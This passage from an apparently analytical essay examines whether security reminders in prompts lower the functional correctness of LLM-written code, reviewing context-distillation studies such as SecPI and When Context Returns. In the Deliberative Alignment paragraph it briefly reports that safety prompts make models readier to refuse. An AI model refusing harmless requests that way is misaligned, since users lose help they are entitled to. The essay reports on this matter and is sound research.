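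Other comparisons also suggest that weaker models lose more. Models that write a reasoning trace lost less on BaxBench, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the weakest of the four recent agents, lost the most, and Qi and colleagues' requirements hurt GPT-4.1-mini far more than Claude Sonnet 4.5. In Zheng and colleagues' experiments, written reasoning hurt smaller models more. This is the reverse of the pattern in soccer players. We would expect it if a reminder makes the task harder, since stronger performers can cope better with the difficulty.

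There are exceptions, however. When Vero and colleagues ran Claude 3.5 Sonnet as an agent, it wrote more working programs without a reminder than the bare model did, but it also lost more with one:

| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | No reminder | Generic reminder | Oracle reminder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare model | 53.6% | 45.5% (−8.1) | 41.0% (−12.6) |
| Agent | 59.5% | 47.7% (−11.8) | 45.9% (−13.6) |

The agent is better at the task and loses more, as the fourth premise predicts. But its extra skill came from tools, not practice, since the weights were the same. The difference in losses may also be chance. If the agent attempted each of its 351 tasks once per prompt, the standard error of its 11.8-point loss is up to 3.7 points, as large as the gap between the two losses with the generic reminder.

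On Liu and colleagues' grammar task, written reasoning removed a similar share of each model's above-chance score, 62% for GPT-4o and 56% for Llama 3.1 8B. The raw drops were 23 points and two points, which makes the task look like another exception. But guessing gives 50%, and the Llama model scored only 53.5% when it answered directly, so it could lose only 3.5 points before reaching chance. On the task with faces, the best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, was among the least affected, falling from 97.8% to 94.8%.

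*The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) cites research in which the best length for written reasoning became shorter as models became more capable. This resembles an expert who no longer needs to spell out the steps. The explanation in that research is that errors accumulate with each step, much as Masters thought every extra command to the muscles adds a chance of error. But needing fewer steps is different from doing worse when someone mentions security.

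Explicit monitoring theory also predicts that a single model should lose more performance on tasks it does well, so comparing models may not be the right test. The evidence on this prediction is limited. Zhong and colleagues' style rules harmed Claude 4 Opus only on contest problems, which is the opposite of what the theory predicts. The Qwen model in *SyntaxBench* lost accuracy on tasks it could nearly always do, but it lost less after four examples, when it was better at the tasks, than after one.

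Someone could still defend the human explanation in two ways. Flegal's conjecture about the very best golfers may also hold for models, with today's strongest skilled enough to avoid the disruption. Or a strong model may have practised writing both secure and insecure programs, so that a reminder simply makes it switch routines. Both defences are reasonable, but accepting either means giving up the prediction that made the theory easy to test. The second also implies that reminders no longer disturb a routine in strong models at all.

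### An experiment that could separate the explanations

Each of the experiments so far changed several things at once. A better one would give the same tasks to the same models with four versions of the prompt:

- No reminder.
- An irrelevant reminder of the same length as the others, for example about the layout of printed reports.
- A step reminder, which tells the model to attend to each step of its code as it writes.
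- A security reminder.

A model could show that it is following the step reminder, as the golfers did by saying "stop", if it added a short comment to each block of code describing what the block does. These comments would make the output longer, so the other three versions should require comments of equal length with fixed content, such as the names of the months. These fixed comments would serve the same purpose as Zheng and colleagues' sonnets.

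Half of the tasks should involve security, like the web calculator, and half should not, like sorting a short list of numbers, so that the ordinary solution is already secure. The models should range from weak to strong, ideally within one developer's series, and answer once without running their code. Researchers should use a separate set of attempts to measure how well a model does each task, to avoid the automatic loss in Qi and colleagues' experiment.

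The explanations then make different predictions:

| Explanation | Irrelevant reminder | Step reminder | Security reminder, task without security content | Security reminder, task with security content | Most affected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model monitors a practised routine | No loss | Largest loss, with possible gains on unpractised tasks | Some loss | Some loss | Strong models, on tasks they do well |
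| Secure programs take more work | No loss | No loss | Little or no loss | Loss | Weak models |
| Any added instruction distracts | Loss | Similar loss | Similar loss | Similar loss, or more | Weak models |
| The model becomes too strict | No loss | No loss | Loss only where tests send unusual input | Loss, mostly from rejected input | No clear prediction |

The step reminder is the most informative addition, because none of the coding experiments so far has included one. If it breaks programs that strong models normally get right and helps weak models, something like the human effect exists in language models. That result alone wouldn't show that the effect causes the losses from security reminders. The security reminder would also have to do harm on tasks without security content, and the errors would have to appear in ordinary code. Someone would still have to read the failures, because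 a model might add needless checks even when sorting numbers.

More than one explanation may be true. If an irrelevant reminder lowered the success rate by one percentage point and a security reminder lowered it by four, distraction might account for about a quarter of the security reminder's effect. The experiment would therefore have to measure small differences. For a model that succeeds on 89% of tasks, it would need about 3,800 attempts with each version of the prompt, or 380 tasks with ten attempts at each, to have an 80% chance of detecting a true drop of two points. Testing four prompts on two kinds of task would require roughly 30,000 short programs per model.

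## Training the security procedure into the weights

A developer who thinks that keeping a security reminder in the context does harm can remove it and train the model to behave as if it were still there. Charakorn, Cetin and colleagues (2026), in *Doc-to-LoRA*, call safety prompts "prime candidates" for this, because they otherwise have to stay in the context for as long as the model is in use. It is less clear that training also recovers the working programs lost to the reminder. In *SecPI*, the closest thing to a test, four models trained on a security procedure wrote more programs that both worked and were secure. But on security-related tasks they wrote fewer working programs than before training, and no more than they wrote with the procedure in the prompt.

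### Copying a model that has the instruction

Context distillation uses two models, a teacher and a student, which often start with the same weights. The teacher receives an instruction and a task, while the student receives only the task. At each point in an output, both models give a probability to every possible next token. Training adjusts the student's weights to bring its probabilities closer to the teacher's, by minimising this quantity:

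loss = average over x and y of (1/n) × Σₜ D( T(· | c, x, y₁…yₜ₋₁) ‖ S(· | x, y₁…yₜ₋₁) )

- x is the task and c is the instruction.
- y is an output of n tokens, and yₜ is its t-th token.
- T gives the teacher's probabilities for the next token, based on the instruction, the task and the output so far.
- S gives the student's probabilities, based on the same text without the instruction.
- D is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are.

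For two sets of probabilities P and Q, the divergence is:

D(P ‖ Q) = Σ over all tokens v of P(v) × log( P(v) / Q(v) )

Suppose a program has just read a new user's password, and only two continuations are possible. The teacher, which has been told to write secure code, assigns 80% probability to hashing the password and 20% to storing it in plain text. The student assigns them 30% and 70%. The divergence is 0.8 × log(0.8/0.3) + 0.2 × log(0.2/0.7), or about 0.53. The divergence would be zero if the student's probabilities matched the teacher's.

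A student that matched its teacher everywhere would therefore write broken programs as often as the teacher does. Internalisation can remove the loss only with something else, such as a better teacher or a filter that discards broken programs.

### Saved outputs and the student's own outputs

The formula does not specify whether the teacher or the student generates y. In the older method, the teacher generates the outputs in advance and the student is trained on them. Developers often save only the text and fine-tune the student on it, which means training it further to give each saved token a higher probability. With enough outputs, this has much the same effect as minimising the divergence, because the average fine-tuning loss differs from the divergence only by a term that does not depend on the student.

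Saved outputs don't show the student how to continue after a mistake that the teacher never made, such as leaving out the command to open a file on line 10. The student will sometimes make such mistakes once it is in use and writing its own text.

In on-policy distillation, the student writes the output without the instruction. The teacher, which has the instruction in its context, then computes next-token probabilities at each point in that output. The student learns from these what the teacher would have done in the situations the student gets into.

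In *On-Policy Context Distillation for Language Models*, Ye, Dong and colleagues (2026) compared the two methods using a system prompt written for medical questions. They also reversed the divergence to D(S ‖ T), which mainly penalises a student for assigning high probability to tokens that have low probability under the teacher. The table gives the percentage of 500 test questions that each model answered correctly.

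| Model | No prompt | Prompt in context | Trained on saved outputs | Trained on its own outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 68.4 | 72.2 | 75.2 | 76.7 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 59.4 | 66.4 | 71.0 | 76.3 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 46.4 | 52.6 | 58.5 | 62.3 |

The trained models did better than the same models with the prompt. Training that only reproduced the prompt's effect would have matched the prompted models, not beaten them, so practice on medical questions probably helped in some way unrelated to the prompt. The prompt also improved the models' answers when it was in the context, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether training can undo harm from an instruction.

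On-policy training also seems to damage other abilities less. When Ye and colleagues distilled a prompt for recognising unsafe posts, the student trained on its own outputs kept about four more points of accuracy on medical questions than the one trained on saved outputs.

#### An instruction that hurts in the prompt and helps in training

Yu, Han and colleagues (2026) studied a more relevant case in *Instruct, Not Answer*. They trained Qwen3-1.7B, a very small model, to translate English statements into formal logic so that a solver program could answer a question about them. They also wrote five short instructions against common mistakes, such as using two names for the same concept.

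Most of these instructions made the small model worse when placed in its own prompt. On ProverQA, one of three sets of problems, the instruction about names lowered its score by 2.0 points. The score estimates how often four attempts at a problem would all succeed. Yu and colleagues then gave the instruction only to a teacher model and trained the small model on-policy. With Qwen3-4B as the teacher, the small model scored 13.0 points higher than when the teacher had no instruction, and with Qwen3-8B it scored 3.3 points higher.

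Ye and colleagues report a similar result in mathematics. An 8-billion-parameter model wrote notes based on earlier problems. Putting these notes in smaller models' prompts lowered their scores, but the smaller models improved when they learned from the larger model while it used the notes.

These are the best examples of a text that harms a model when it is in the context but helps through training. But in both cases the teacher was larger than the student. A larger model may be able to follow the instruction without being disrupted by it, in which case the student copies undisrupted work. A test of whether moving the instruction out of the context is enough would have to use the same small model that the instruction had harmed as the teacher.

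The 13-point gain also came from the best of five instructions. Averaged over all five, the gain on ProverQA was 6.8 points with the smaller teacher and 1.5 with the larger one, and on another set of problems average accuracy fell with either teacher. The student also doesn't seem to have learned the rule in the instruction about names. After training with that instruction, it gave one concept several names slightly more often than before, and its accuracy rose because it made fewer mistakes of other kinds.

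### An early safety prompt

For *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, Askell, Bai and colleagues at Anthropic (2021) wrote a long safety prompt made of sample conversations with a helpful, honest and harmless assistant. They then used context distillation to train models of several sizes to behave without the prompt as they had with it. The distilled models did about as well as the prompted ones on tests of helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness.

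The researchers also checked for what they called an alignment tax, a loss of ordinary ability in exchange for better behaviour. On a test of predicting the last word of a passage, both the prompt and distillation slightly reduced the models' accuracy. They concluded that mild interventions like these do not compromise large models. The small drop after distillation is expected from the formula, since a student that copies a slightly worse teacher should become slightly worse too.

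### How SecPI trains a model

*SecPI*, from April 2026, applies the idea to secure code. The researchers started with a tenth of KodCode, a public collection of 487,000 programming problems, and used a language model to pick out those whose solutions might contain a vulnerability. This left 1,327 problems, all in Python. Most were easy, and the most common risks included functions that call themselves without limit and file paths that lead outside the intended folder.

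DeepSeek R1, a large reasoning model, served as the teacher and solved each problem once. Its prompt asked for secure code and laid out a procedure:

1. Identify CWEs that might apply to the task.
2. Write code that works.
3. Make sure that the code contains none of those weaknesses "while keeping it functional".

The researchers saved each reasoning trace with its program, removed the security instructions from the prompt, and fine-tuned the student model to produce the trace and program from the task alone. Training a 32-billion-parameter model this way cost less than $100, including running the teacher model.

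This is distillation from saved outputs, with DeepSeek R1, a different and stronger model, as the teacher. The researchers don't describe discarding programs that failed tests, and they suggest selecting better outputs as future work. Any broken programs that R1 wrote under the security prompt therefore became training examples for the student.

They trained four open-weight reasoning models. QwQ 32B had learned to reason through reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful answers. The other three, whose names end in "-D", had learned from the outputs of DeepSeek R1. All four are much weaker than the leading models of late 2026.

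### Prompting and training on the same models

*SecPI* presents internalisation as less damaging to performance than prompting. On LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems unrelated to security, a security prompt lowered o4-mini's score by 4.1 points and o3's by 6.2 (or 7.1 in the full table of results). In the paper's summary, the trained models ranged from a loss of 6.8 points to a gain of about 2. But o4-mini and o3, both OpenAI models, were only prompted, and a fair comparison needs the same model under both treatments. An appendix makes that comparison for the four open-weight models, and the table gives their functional correctness on LiveCodeBench, in percent.

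| Model | No security text | Generic reminder | Structured prompt | Trained, no security text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ 32B | 59.4 | 57.6 | 59.4 | 52.6 |
| Qwen 32B-D | 53.2 | 54.4 | 52.3 | 55.3 |
| Qwen 14B-D | 52.0 | 46.2 | 48.5 | 45.0 |
| Llama 70B-D | 53.8 | 52.3 | 54.7 | 55.3 |

Compared with no security text, scores fell by an average of 2.0 points with the generic reminder, 0.9 with the structured prompt and 2.6 after training, so training no longer has an advantage over prompting. Training raised the scores of two models slightly and lowered those of the other two by about seven points each.

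These averages are imprecise. The scores are consistent with one attempt at each of 342 problems, which would make the standard error of a single difference about 3.8 points. The researchers attribute QwQ's loss to the difficulty of further training a model that has been through reinforcement learning. That may be part of the cause, but Qwen 14B-D, which did not learn its reasoning through reinforcement learning, lost slightly more.

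Contest problems have no attacker to defend against, so the generic reminder should do little or no harm on them if reminders lower correctness only by making programs harder to write. With the reminder, correctness fell by an average of about 3 points over the four open models and OpenAI's two, roughly twice the standard error. So a security reminder probably does some harm even where there is nothing to secure. Needless checks, distraction and monitoring of a routine could each produce such a loss, and we can't tell them apart from the scores alone.

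#### Security tasks

The main result comes from CWEval, a benchmark of 119 short tasks in five programming languages. Training raised QwQ's joint rate from 48.2% to 62.2%, while the structured prompt alone reached 60.7%. For the other three models, training beat the structured prompt by 2.5 to 6.0 points.

*SecPI* doesn't list functional correctness on CWEval, but dividing the joint rate by the share of working programs that are secure gives an approximate value. Each cell below gives the joint rate followed by the calculated functional correctness, in percent.

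| Model | No security text | Generic reminder | Structured prompt | Trained, no security text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ 32B | 48.2 / 84 | 54.1 / 82 | 60.7 / 78 | 62.2 / 71 |
| Qwen 32B-D | 46.9 / 74 | 41.8 / 67 | 48.1 / 64 | 54.1 / 63 |
| Qwen 14B-D | 29.6 / 55 | 31.1 / 50 | 32.9 / 51 | 37.1 / 49 |
| Llama 70B-D | 40.8 / 67 | 45.7 / 67 | 46.7 / 64 | 49.2 / 62 |

After training, all four models wrote fewer working programs than they had without any security text, by 5 to 13 points. The average loss was 8.6 points, compared with 5.9 for the structured prompt and 3.5 for the generic reminder. Every trained model also showed a loss on BaxBench, although a smaller one. These figures are strong evidence against the claim that internalisation removes the loss.

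Per 100 programs, training QwQ added 14 that were both working and secure and about 13 that were broken, and removed about 27 that worked but were insecure. That is a good trade-off for most users. A user who would otherwise have used the structured prompt gains much less, because training added only 1.5 working, secure programs per 100 over the prompt, along with about seven broken ones. QwQ is the least favourable case. For Qwen 32B-D, training added six working, secure programs per 100 over the prompt and almost no broken ones.

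Functional correctness mostly falls from left to right in the table, as the secure share of working programs rises. For QwQ, that share rises from 57.5% to 66.1%, 77.6% and 87.5%. The number of broken programs seems to depend more on how much security work a model attempts than on whether the instruction is in the context or the weights. This pattern is consistent with a trade-off between security and correctness, but part of it may be arithmetic. Functional correctness is calculated by dividing by the secure share, so any error in that share pushes the two numbers in opposite directions.

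#### When a model learns from its own outputs

A stronger teacher complicates the comparison because QwQ was also learning to write like DeepSeek R1. The researchers therefore tried other teachers, including the student itself. Using the student as its own teacher is the closest they come to moving an instruction from a model's context into its weights.

After training on its own outputs, QwQ reached a joint rate of 56.8% on CWEval and solved 55.8% of the LiveCodeBench problems, slightly below the 60.7% and 59.4% it had reached with the structured prompt in its context. Qwen 32B-D, also trained on its own outputs, did about as well as with the prompt on CWEval (47.6% against 48.1%) and better on LiveCodeBench (55.3% against 52.3%). The differences are small enough to be chance, and these two cases show no consistent sign that a model works better once it no longer needs the instruction in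 its prompt.

### Why the best prompt was the worst to train on

The researchers also tried a prompt that named the weaknesses each task was prone to, much like the oracle reminders in BaxBench. This prompt gave the best results of any prompt when it was in QwQ's context. But QwQ wrote much less secure code after training on outputs generated with this prompt than after training on outputs generated with the structured prompt.

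When the teacher was told that a task was prone to code injection, it treated this as a requirement and went straight to the defence, without first working out from the task that injection was a risk. The student receives no such hint, so it has to identify the risk itself, but the saved traces contain no examples of this step. With the structured prompt, the teacher had to find the risks itself, so its traces include the whole procedure.

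In the formula, the structured prompt makes c the same for every task. Because c then contains no information about x, the student has everything it needs to match the teacher. The other prompt makes c different for each task, so the student can match the teacher only by learning to infer the missing c from x, and the teacher's traces don't show how to do that.

Yu and colleagues found the same difference in their logic problems. They gave the teacher either general instructions or "gold" solutions, which were the correct translations of each problem. The gold solutions usually helped the student on the kind of problem it had trained on and hurt it on others. For example, training on one set of problems with gold solutions lowered the ProverQA score by about 14 points, compared with using a teacher that had no extra information. The general instruction about names raised the score by 3 to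 4 points.

#### Losses in models that reason at length

A student model can also lose the habit of checking its own work when its teacher has too much information that the student lacks. In *Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models*, Kaur, Ri and colleagues (2026) trained five reasoning models, each using a copy of itself as the teacher, and showed a worked solution only to the teacher. All five then did worse on average in competition mathematics, losing up to 17% of their original score.

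Students improved when they learned on-policy from a larger teacher that wasn't shown the solution, so the training method alone didn't cause the damage. Showing the teacher the solution reversed the gain. The damage also grew with the amount of information the teacher received, as a full solution did more harm than the final answer alone.

Kaur and colleagues examined which tokens the teacher discouraged. In one trace that went on to reach the right answer, the student wrote "but" and reconsidered. The teacher's log-probability for that word was 12.7 lower than the student's. Assuming natural logarithms, the teacher gave the word a probability about 300,000 times lower. A model that has been given the solution has no need to hesitate, and training on its probabilities discourages hesitation in a student that hasn't been given the solution. In one comparison, a student wrote "wait" 3.85 times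 per thousand tokens before training and 2.54 times after learning from a larger teacher with worked solutions. When the teacher didn't have the solutions, the rate hardly changed.

Kaur's team doesn't claim to have shown that fewer hesitations caused the lower scores. But *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?* (2026), by a different team, also links the losses to reasoning that expresses less doubt. *Self-Distillation Zero* (2026) reports losses of 8 to 11 points on three mathematics tests when Qwen3-4B wrote out its reasoning during training, and almost none when it didn't. This last paper's team overlaps with Kaur's, so its result is not fully independent.

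Gains from this kind of training may be fragile too. Adhinarta, Wu and colleagues (2026) re-examined two popular methods in *Does self-distillation improve reasoning?*, using tasks that included programming. The reported gains did not consistently carry over to unseen problems, and the extra information in the teacher's context explained little of the gains.

A security instruction reveals much less about the answer than a worked solution does, so distilling one should do less harm of this kind. None of these experiments tested that with secure code. If the harm did carry over, it could be serious, because models often notice risks when they reconsider their work. In one trace in *SecPI*, the trained QwQ had to write a function that greets a user by name on a web page. It first considered the size of the text buffer, then reread the task, noticed that a browser would display the result, and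 only then added code to stop a user from hiding a script in their name. A student that had learned not to reconsider its work might have dealt only with the buffer and missed the script risk.

### A reminder the model writes for itself

The trained models still reason about security in words. On CWEval, between 40% and 55% of the untrained models' traces contained a word from a list that included "attack", "sanitize" and "validation". After training, at least 99% did, without any mention of security in the prompt. The list is broad, since a programmer could write "validation" without thinking of attackers. But a stricter measure, which counts words specific to each task's weaknesses, also rose, from 14.5% to 51.8% for QwQ.

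Because the trace becomes part of the model's context, training replaced the user's sentence about security with the model's own text. The model has learned to cue itself, like a golfer who no longer needs a coach because he recites the coach's checklist before every putt. His putting would not be automatic in the sense that matters for motor skill, since he still attends to the steps. According to reinvestment theory, reciting the rules puts him at risk of disrupting his stroke.

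The model seems to have learned a general habit of looking for weaknesses. After training only on injection tasks, QwQ improved by about nine points on memory-error tasks. After training only on memory-error tasks, it improved by about 25 points on injection tasks. It even improved after training on practical problems that the filter had judged irrelevant to security, presumably because the teacher's traces still included checks for risks.

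This limits what the experiment can show about interference. If text about security in the context disrupts a model's programming, the trained models should still be disrupted, because they write such text themselves nearly every time. Their loss of working programs therefore neither supports nor refutes the human explanation. A more informative test would delete the security passages from a trace before the model writes its program. If the program then worked more often and stayed secure, that would show that the passages had been disrupting the programming and that the procedure was in the weights.

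Deliberative alignment, an earlier method from OpenAI, trains this habit on purpose. In *Deliberative Alignment*, Guan, Joglekar and colleagues (2024) had a model answer requests with the relevant safety policy in its context and reason about what the policy required. They kept the answers that a second model judged best, removed the policy from the prompts, fine-tuned on the remaining text, and then used reinforcement learning. The resulting models recalled the policy in their traces and reasoned from it. They were harder to trick into harmful answers and also refused fewer harmless requests, so their judgement seems to have improved, whereas a safety prompt mostly makes a model readier to refuse. The filtering and reinforcement learning may explain the improvement as much as the move from context to weights does.

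To get closer to automaticity, a model would have to learn to leave out the written steps. AlphaGo Zero, which taught itself the board game Go, did something similar when it found good moves with a slow search and trained its network to suggest them directly. *Learning through Internalization* (2026) studied the same process in language models on simple artificial tasks and found that success varied with the task and the training method. It also warns of unexpected harm to a system's broader abilities. For secure code, the trained model would go straight to the program that parses the sum safely, as a practised typist goes straight to the right key. Even then, repeating an instruction the model had absorbed might disrupt it. *When Context Returns* (2026) found that giving such an instruction back can overturn correct answers.

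### Training without the rule

PurpCode, from 2025, also trains secure coding into the weights, but by a different method. It trains a model on explicit security rules and then uses reinforcement learning on 78,000 examples. In the tests for *SecPI*, the trained model reached a joint rate of 30.9% on CWEval and solved 26.3% of the LiveCodeBench problems, about half as many as the four reasoning models. PurpCode started from a model that doesn't write reasoning traces, and the comparison doesn't include that model's score before training, so the low LiveCodeBench score may have little to do with the security training.

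SafeCoder (2024) fine-tunes a model on examples of secure and vulnerable code so that it comes to prefer secure code. It is the most similar of these methods to implicit motor learning, because the model learns from the examples without being given a written rule. If only explicit rules in the context caused the disruption, SafeCoder should avoid it.

Training the security procedure into the weights doesn't seem to prevent a loss of functional correctness. Dai, Xu and Tao (2025), in *A Comprehensive Study of LLM Secure Code Generation*, tested SafeCoder and three other methods on more than 2,000 tasks. Earlier evaluations had usually measured security and functional correctness on separate sets of tasks. When Dai and colleagues measured both on the same programs, most of the methods lowered functional correctness, and several also lowered the share of programs that were both secure and correct.

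On one benchmark, between 21% and 84% of the programs that had been both working and secure before SafeCoder's training stopped working afterwards, depending on the model. Ordinary variation between attempts could explain much of the 21% but is unlikely to explain the 84%.

Dai and colleagues read 20 cases in which DeepSeek-Coder had written a working but insecure program before SafeCoder's training, and a broken one that the scanners rated secure after it. In 12 of them, the model had left out the vulnerable code, along with whatever that code was meant to do. In another five, the vulnerability was still there and the scanners had missed it. One would expect a model to leave code out if it had learned which lines to avoid without learning what to write instead, rather than if a practised routine had been disturbed. There was also no security instruction in the context that could have disturbed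 one.

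## Giving the instruction back to a model that has absorbed it

A developer who has trained a security procedure into a model may leave the old reminder in its system prompt, and a cautious user may add another. In June 2026, a team at Tsinghua University reported in *When Context Returns* that repeating an instruction often affects a model trained to absorb it, although it should make no difference if the model has fully absorbed it. With the instruction back in the prompt, trained models got some questions wrong that they had answered correctly without it. The team calls this context-induced degradation, and it is probably the closest counterpart to reinvestment in language model research.

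### Counting the overturned answers

After training its students on-policy, the team gave each one the same questions twice, once without the instruction and once with it. Their main measure is the harm rate:

harm rate = answers right without the instruction but wrong with it ÷ all answers right without it

The clearest case is Llama 3.2 3B, a small model from Meta, tested on 500 multiple-choice medical questions. The instruction was a paragraph asking the model to analyse the options carefully and give reasons for its answer.

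| Llama 3.2 3B | Without the instruction | With the instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 60.0% | 73.2% |
| After training | 74.8% | 65.3% |

Before training, the instruction raised the score by 13.2 points. After training, the model scored slightly higher without the instruction than it had earlier with it, which suggests the training worked. But giving the instruction back lowered the score by 9.5 points.

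The trained model was right both with and without the instruction on 63.1% of questions. The instruction therefore made right answers wrong on 74.8 − 63.1 = 11.7% of questions, or about 58, and wrong answers right on 65.3 − 63.1 = 2.2%, or about 11. Dividing 11.7 by 74.8 gives a harm rate of about 16%. A split of 58 to 11 is far too uneven to be chance, and random sampling can't explain it either, because the model always chose its most probable next token.

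### Fourteen combinations of model and task

The team tested 14 combinations of student and task. Besides the medical questions, the tasks were recognising harmful posts (labelled "safety" below), solving mathematics problems, and playing two simple games. In Sokoban the player pushes a box onto a target, and in FrozenLake the player crosses a grid without stepping into a hole. The teacher was a larger model in two combinations and a copy of the student in the rest. All figures in the table are for trained students, in percent.

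| Task | Student | Without → with the instruction | Change | Harm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban | Qwen3-1.7B, larger teacher | 51.0 → 32.8 | −18.2 | 35.7 |
| Sokoban | Qwen3-4B | 51.8 → 40.6 | −11.2 | 22.1 |
| FrozenLake | Qwen3-4B | 63.8 → 52.6 | −11.2 | 41.2 |
| Medical | Llama 3.2 3B | 74.8 → 65.3 | −9.5 | 15.7 |
| Medical | Llama 3.1 8B | 77.1 → 75.0 | −2.1 | 10.8 |
| Safety | Llama 3.1 8B | 75.3 → 74.2 | −1.1 | 7.5 |
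| Safety | Qwen2.5 7B | 73.3 → 72.2 | −1.1 | 7.4 |
| Safety | Qwen3-8B | 78.5 → 78.2 | −0.3 | 5.5 |
| Mathematics | Qwen3-1.7B | 61.7 → 61.6 | −0.1 | 15.9 |
| Mathematics | Qwen3-8B | 77.4 → 78.4 | +1.0 | 7.1 |
| Medical | Qwen3-8B | 69.3 → 70.4 | +1.1 | 3.7 |
| Safety | Llama 3.2 3B | 73.8 → 77.5 | +3.7 | 4.8 |
| Medical | Qwen2.5 7B | 58.9 → 63.8 | +4.9 | 11.8 |
| FrozenLake | Qwen3-1.7B, larger teacher | 73.4 → 86.5 | +13.1 | 5.6 |

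The team sorts the results into three regimes. In the most common, covering eight of the 14 combinations, returning the instruction lowers accuracy and the harm rate is high. In the second, the instruction still helps, which the team takes as a sign that the student has not fully absorbed it. The best example is the FrozenLake student with a larger teacher. Without the instruction, it won no games before training and 73.4% afterwards, but the trained student won 86.5% when the instruction was returned. In the third, the instruction makes little difference and does little harm.

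Eight of the 14 students did worse, but only four lost more than about two points. The average change across all 14 was a loss of 2.2 points.

An instruction that does nothing can also have a high harm rate, because some results change between any two attempts, as with the SusVibes tasks. This matters for the games and the mathematics, where the models' output was partly random. In mathematics, 9.8% of Qwen3-1.7B's answers went from right to wrong with the instruction and 9.7% went from wrong to right, so its harm rate of 15.9% may be entirely due to chance.

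Chance can't explain the Sokoban result, where adding the instruction turned many wins into losses and almost no losses into wins. But after some general advice, the Sokoban instruction ends with a five-move solution "for the board shown", and the models received the same text for every board. Those moves would presumably fail on most other boards, so a student that had learned to play well could lose by copying them. Llama 3.2 3B's drop on the medical questions is therefore the least confounded of the four large drops.

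Even an almost empty instruction can overturn some answers. For the medical questions, Qwen3-8B's whole instruction was "You are a helpful assistant." This contains nothing medical to absorb, yet the harm rate was 3.7%. Harm rates of a few percent may therefore reflect how sensitive a model is to any change in its prompt.

#### Larger students

If a returned instruction disrupts a practised skill, more capable students might lose more. The team compared students with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters on the safety task, all with Qwen3-8B as the teacher, and the harm rate rose with size. They suggest this is because larger students wrote longer answers (97 tokens on average for the largest, against 80 for the smallest), so small differences accumulated over more tokens. If the harm rate grew in proportion to length, the longer answers would raise it by about a fifth.

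But the other results don't show a consistent effect of size. The 8-billion-parameter Llama had a higher harm rate than the 3-billion-parameter Llama on the safety task but a lower rate on the medical questions. In mathematics, the smaller Qwen3 had the higher rate. Three students on one task are too few to establish that skill makes the problem worse.

### What training leaves unconstrained

The team's explanation is that distillation compares the student with the teacher only when the student does not have the instruction. But the student uses the same weights with or without the instruction, so every update also changes how it responds to the instruction, and nothing in training keeps that response accurate.

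Giving the instruction back could make it take effect twice. In the earlier password example, a student had a 30% chance of hashing a password, and a teacher with a security reminder had an 80% chance. The reminder multiplied the odds of hashing by about 9.3, from 0.43 to 4. A student that had absorbed the reminder would have odds of 4 without seeing it. If seeing it again still multiplied the odds by 9.3, they would rise to about 37, a 97% chance. More hashing would do no harm, but applying an instruction twice could make an already strict input check refuse valid input. The team didn't test for this.

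Another possible explanation is that the instruction has become useless text, which can make a model perform worse. *The Intrusion Pathway* (2026) examines how context that provides no evidence for an answer can have this effect. It leaves the added text in the prompt but replaces some of the model's internal results with those from a run without the text, then measures how much of the effect disappears. In the Qwen model it tested, however, irrelevant text made the right answer more likely. A simple check for the Tsinghua students would be to add an irrelevant paragraph as long as the original instruction. If the paragraph did as much damage as the instruction, the damage would have little to do with having absorbed the instruction.

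### No-Context Anchoring

The team's remedy, No-Context Anchoring, adds the missing constraint. It penalises the student when its output with the instruction differs from its output without it:

total loss = distillation loss + β × A

A = average over x and y of Σₜ D( S(· | x, y₁…yₜ₋₁) ‖ S(· | c, x, y₁…yₜ₋₁) )

The symbols mean the same as in the distillation formula, and the student generates y without the instruction. β sets the strength of the penalty and was 0.5 in most of the experiments. The probabilities without the instruction are treated as a fixed target, or anchor, so the penalty pulls the output with the instruction towards them. The penalty requires one extra pass through the model per training step.

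A also limits how much harm the instruction can do:

average change in the chance of a right answer ≤ √(A ÷ 2)

If A is 0.02, for example, giving the instruction back can change the average chance of a right answer by at most 10 percentage points. A value that low is hard to reach, because A adds up the differences over every token of an answer.

Anchoring reduced the harm rate in 12 of the 14 combinations. Across all 14, the average reduction was 7.2 points and the median was less than four. About four-fifths of the total reduction came from the four students that had lost the most. The table compares ordinary distillation with anchoring for five students, in percent.

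| Task and student | Harm rate | Accuracy without the instruction | Accuracy with the instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical, Llama 3.2 3B | 15.7 → 1.6 | 74.8 → 74.7 | 65.3 → 75.3 |
| Sokoban, Qwen3-1.7B | 35.7 → 2.4 | 51.0 → 52.6 | 32.8 → 53.6 |
| FrozenLake, Qwen3-4B | 41.2 → 19.7 | 63.8 → 69.5 | 52.6 → 65.4 |
| Medical, Qwen2.5 7B | 11.8 → 7.6 | 58.9 → 62.5 | 63.8 → 61.8 |
| FrozenLake, Qwen3-1.7B | 5.6 → 13.3 | 73.4 → 74.5 | 86.5 → 70.1 |

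For Llama 3.2 3B, anchoring removed nearly all the harm with no real downside. It backfired for the last student in the table, which still benefited from the instruction. Anchoring pulled that student's better play with the instruction towards its worse play without it, lowering its win rate with the instruction by 16.4 points. The harm rate also rose very slightly for Qwen3-8B in mathematics, where the instruction was still somewhat useful. The team suggests that future versions should adjust the anchor to how much the student has absorbed.

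A more obvious remedy is to train the student to match the teacher both with and without the instruction. On the medical questions this worked less well for Llama 3.1 8B, whose accuracy with the instruction fell to about 66% after ten training steps before gradually recovering. The team's explanation is that a teacher may have several good ways to answer. The student can closely match the teacher by using one of them with the instruction and another without it, so its outputs in the two cases can still differ greatly.

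Anchoring works by making the instruction almost irrelevant to the model. On 16 Sokoban boards, the model's internal states with and without the instruction were nearly identical at every layer, with a similarity above about 0.997, where 1 means they point in exactly the same direction. This is fine as long as the instruction stays the same. But the experiments don't show whether an anchored model would follow the change if a developer later revised one clause of a security policy.

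### How far the parallel with reinvestment goes

In both reinvestment and context-induced degradation, a rule helps at first, the person or model learns to do without it, and performance falls when the rule returns. Llama 3.2 3B depended on its medical prompt before training, whereas a coding model has no obvious stage at which it depends on a security rule. In this respect, context-induced degradation resembles reinvestment more closely than the effect of an ordinary security reminder does.

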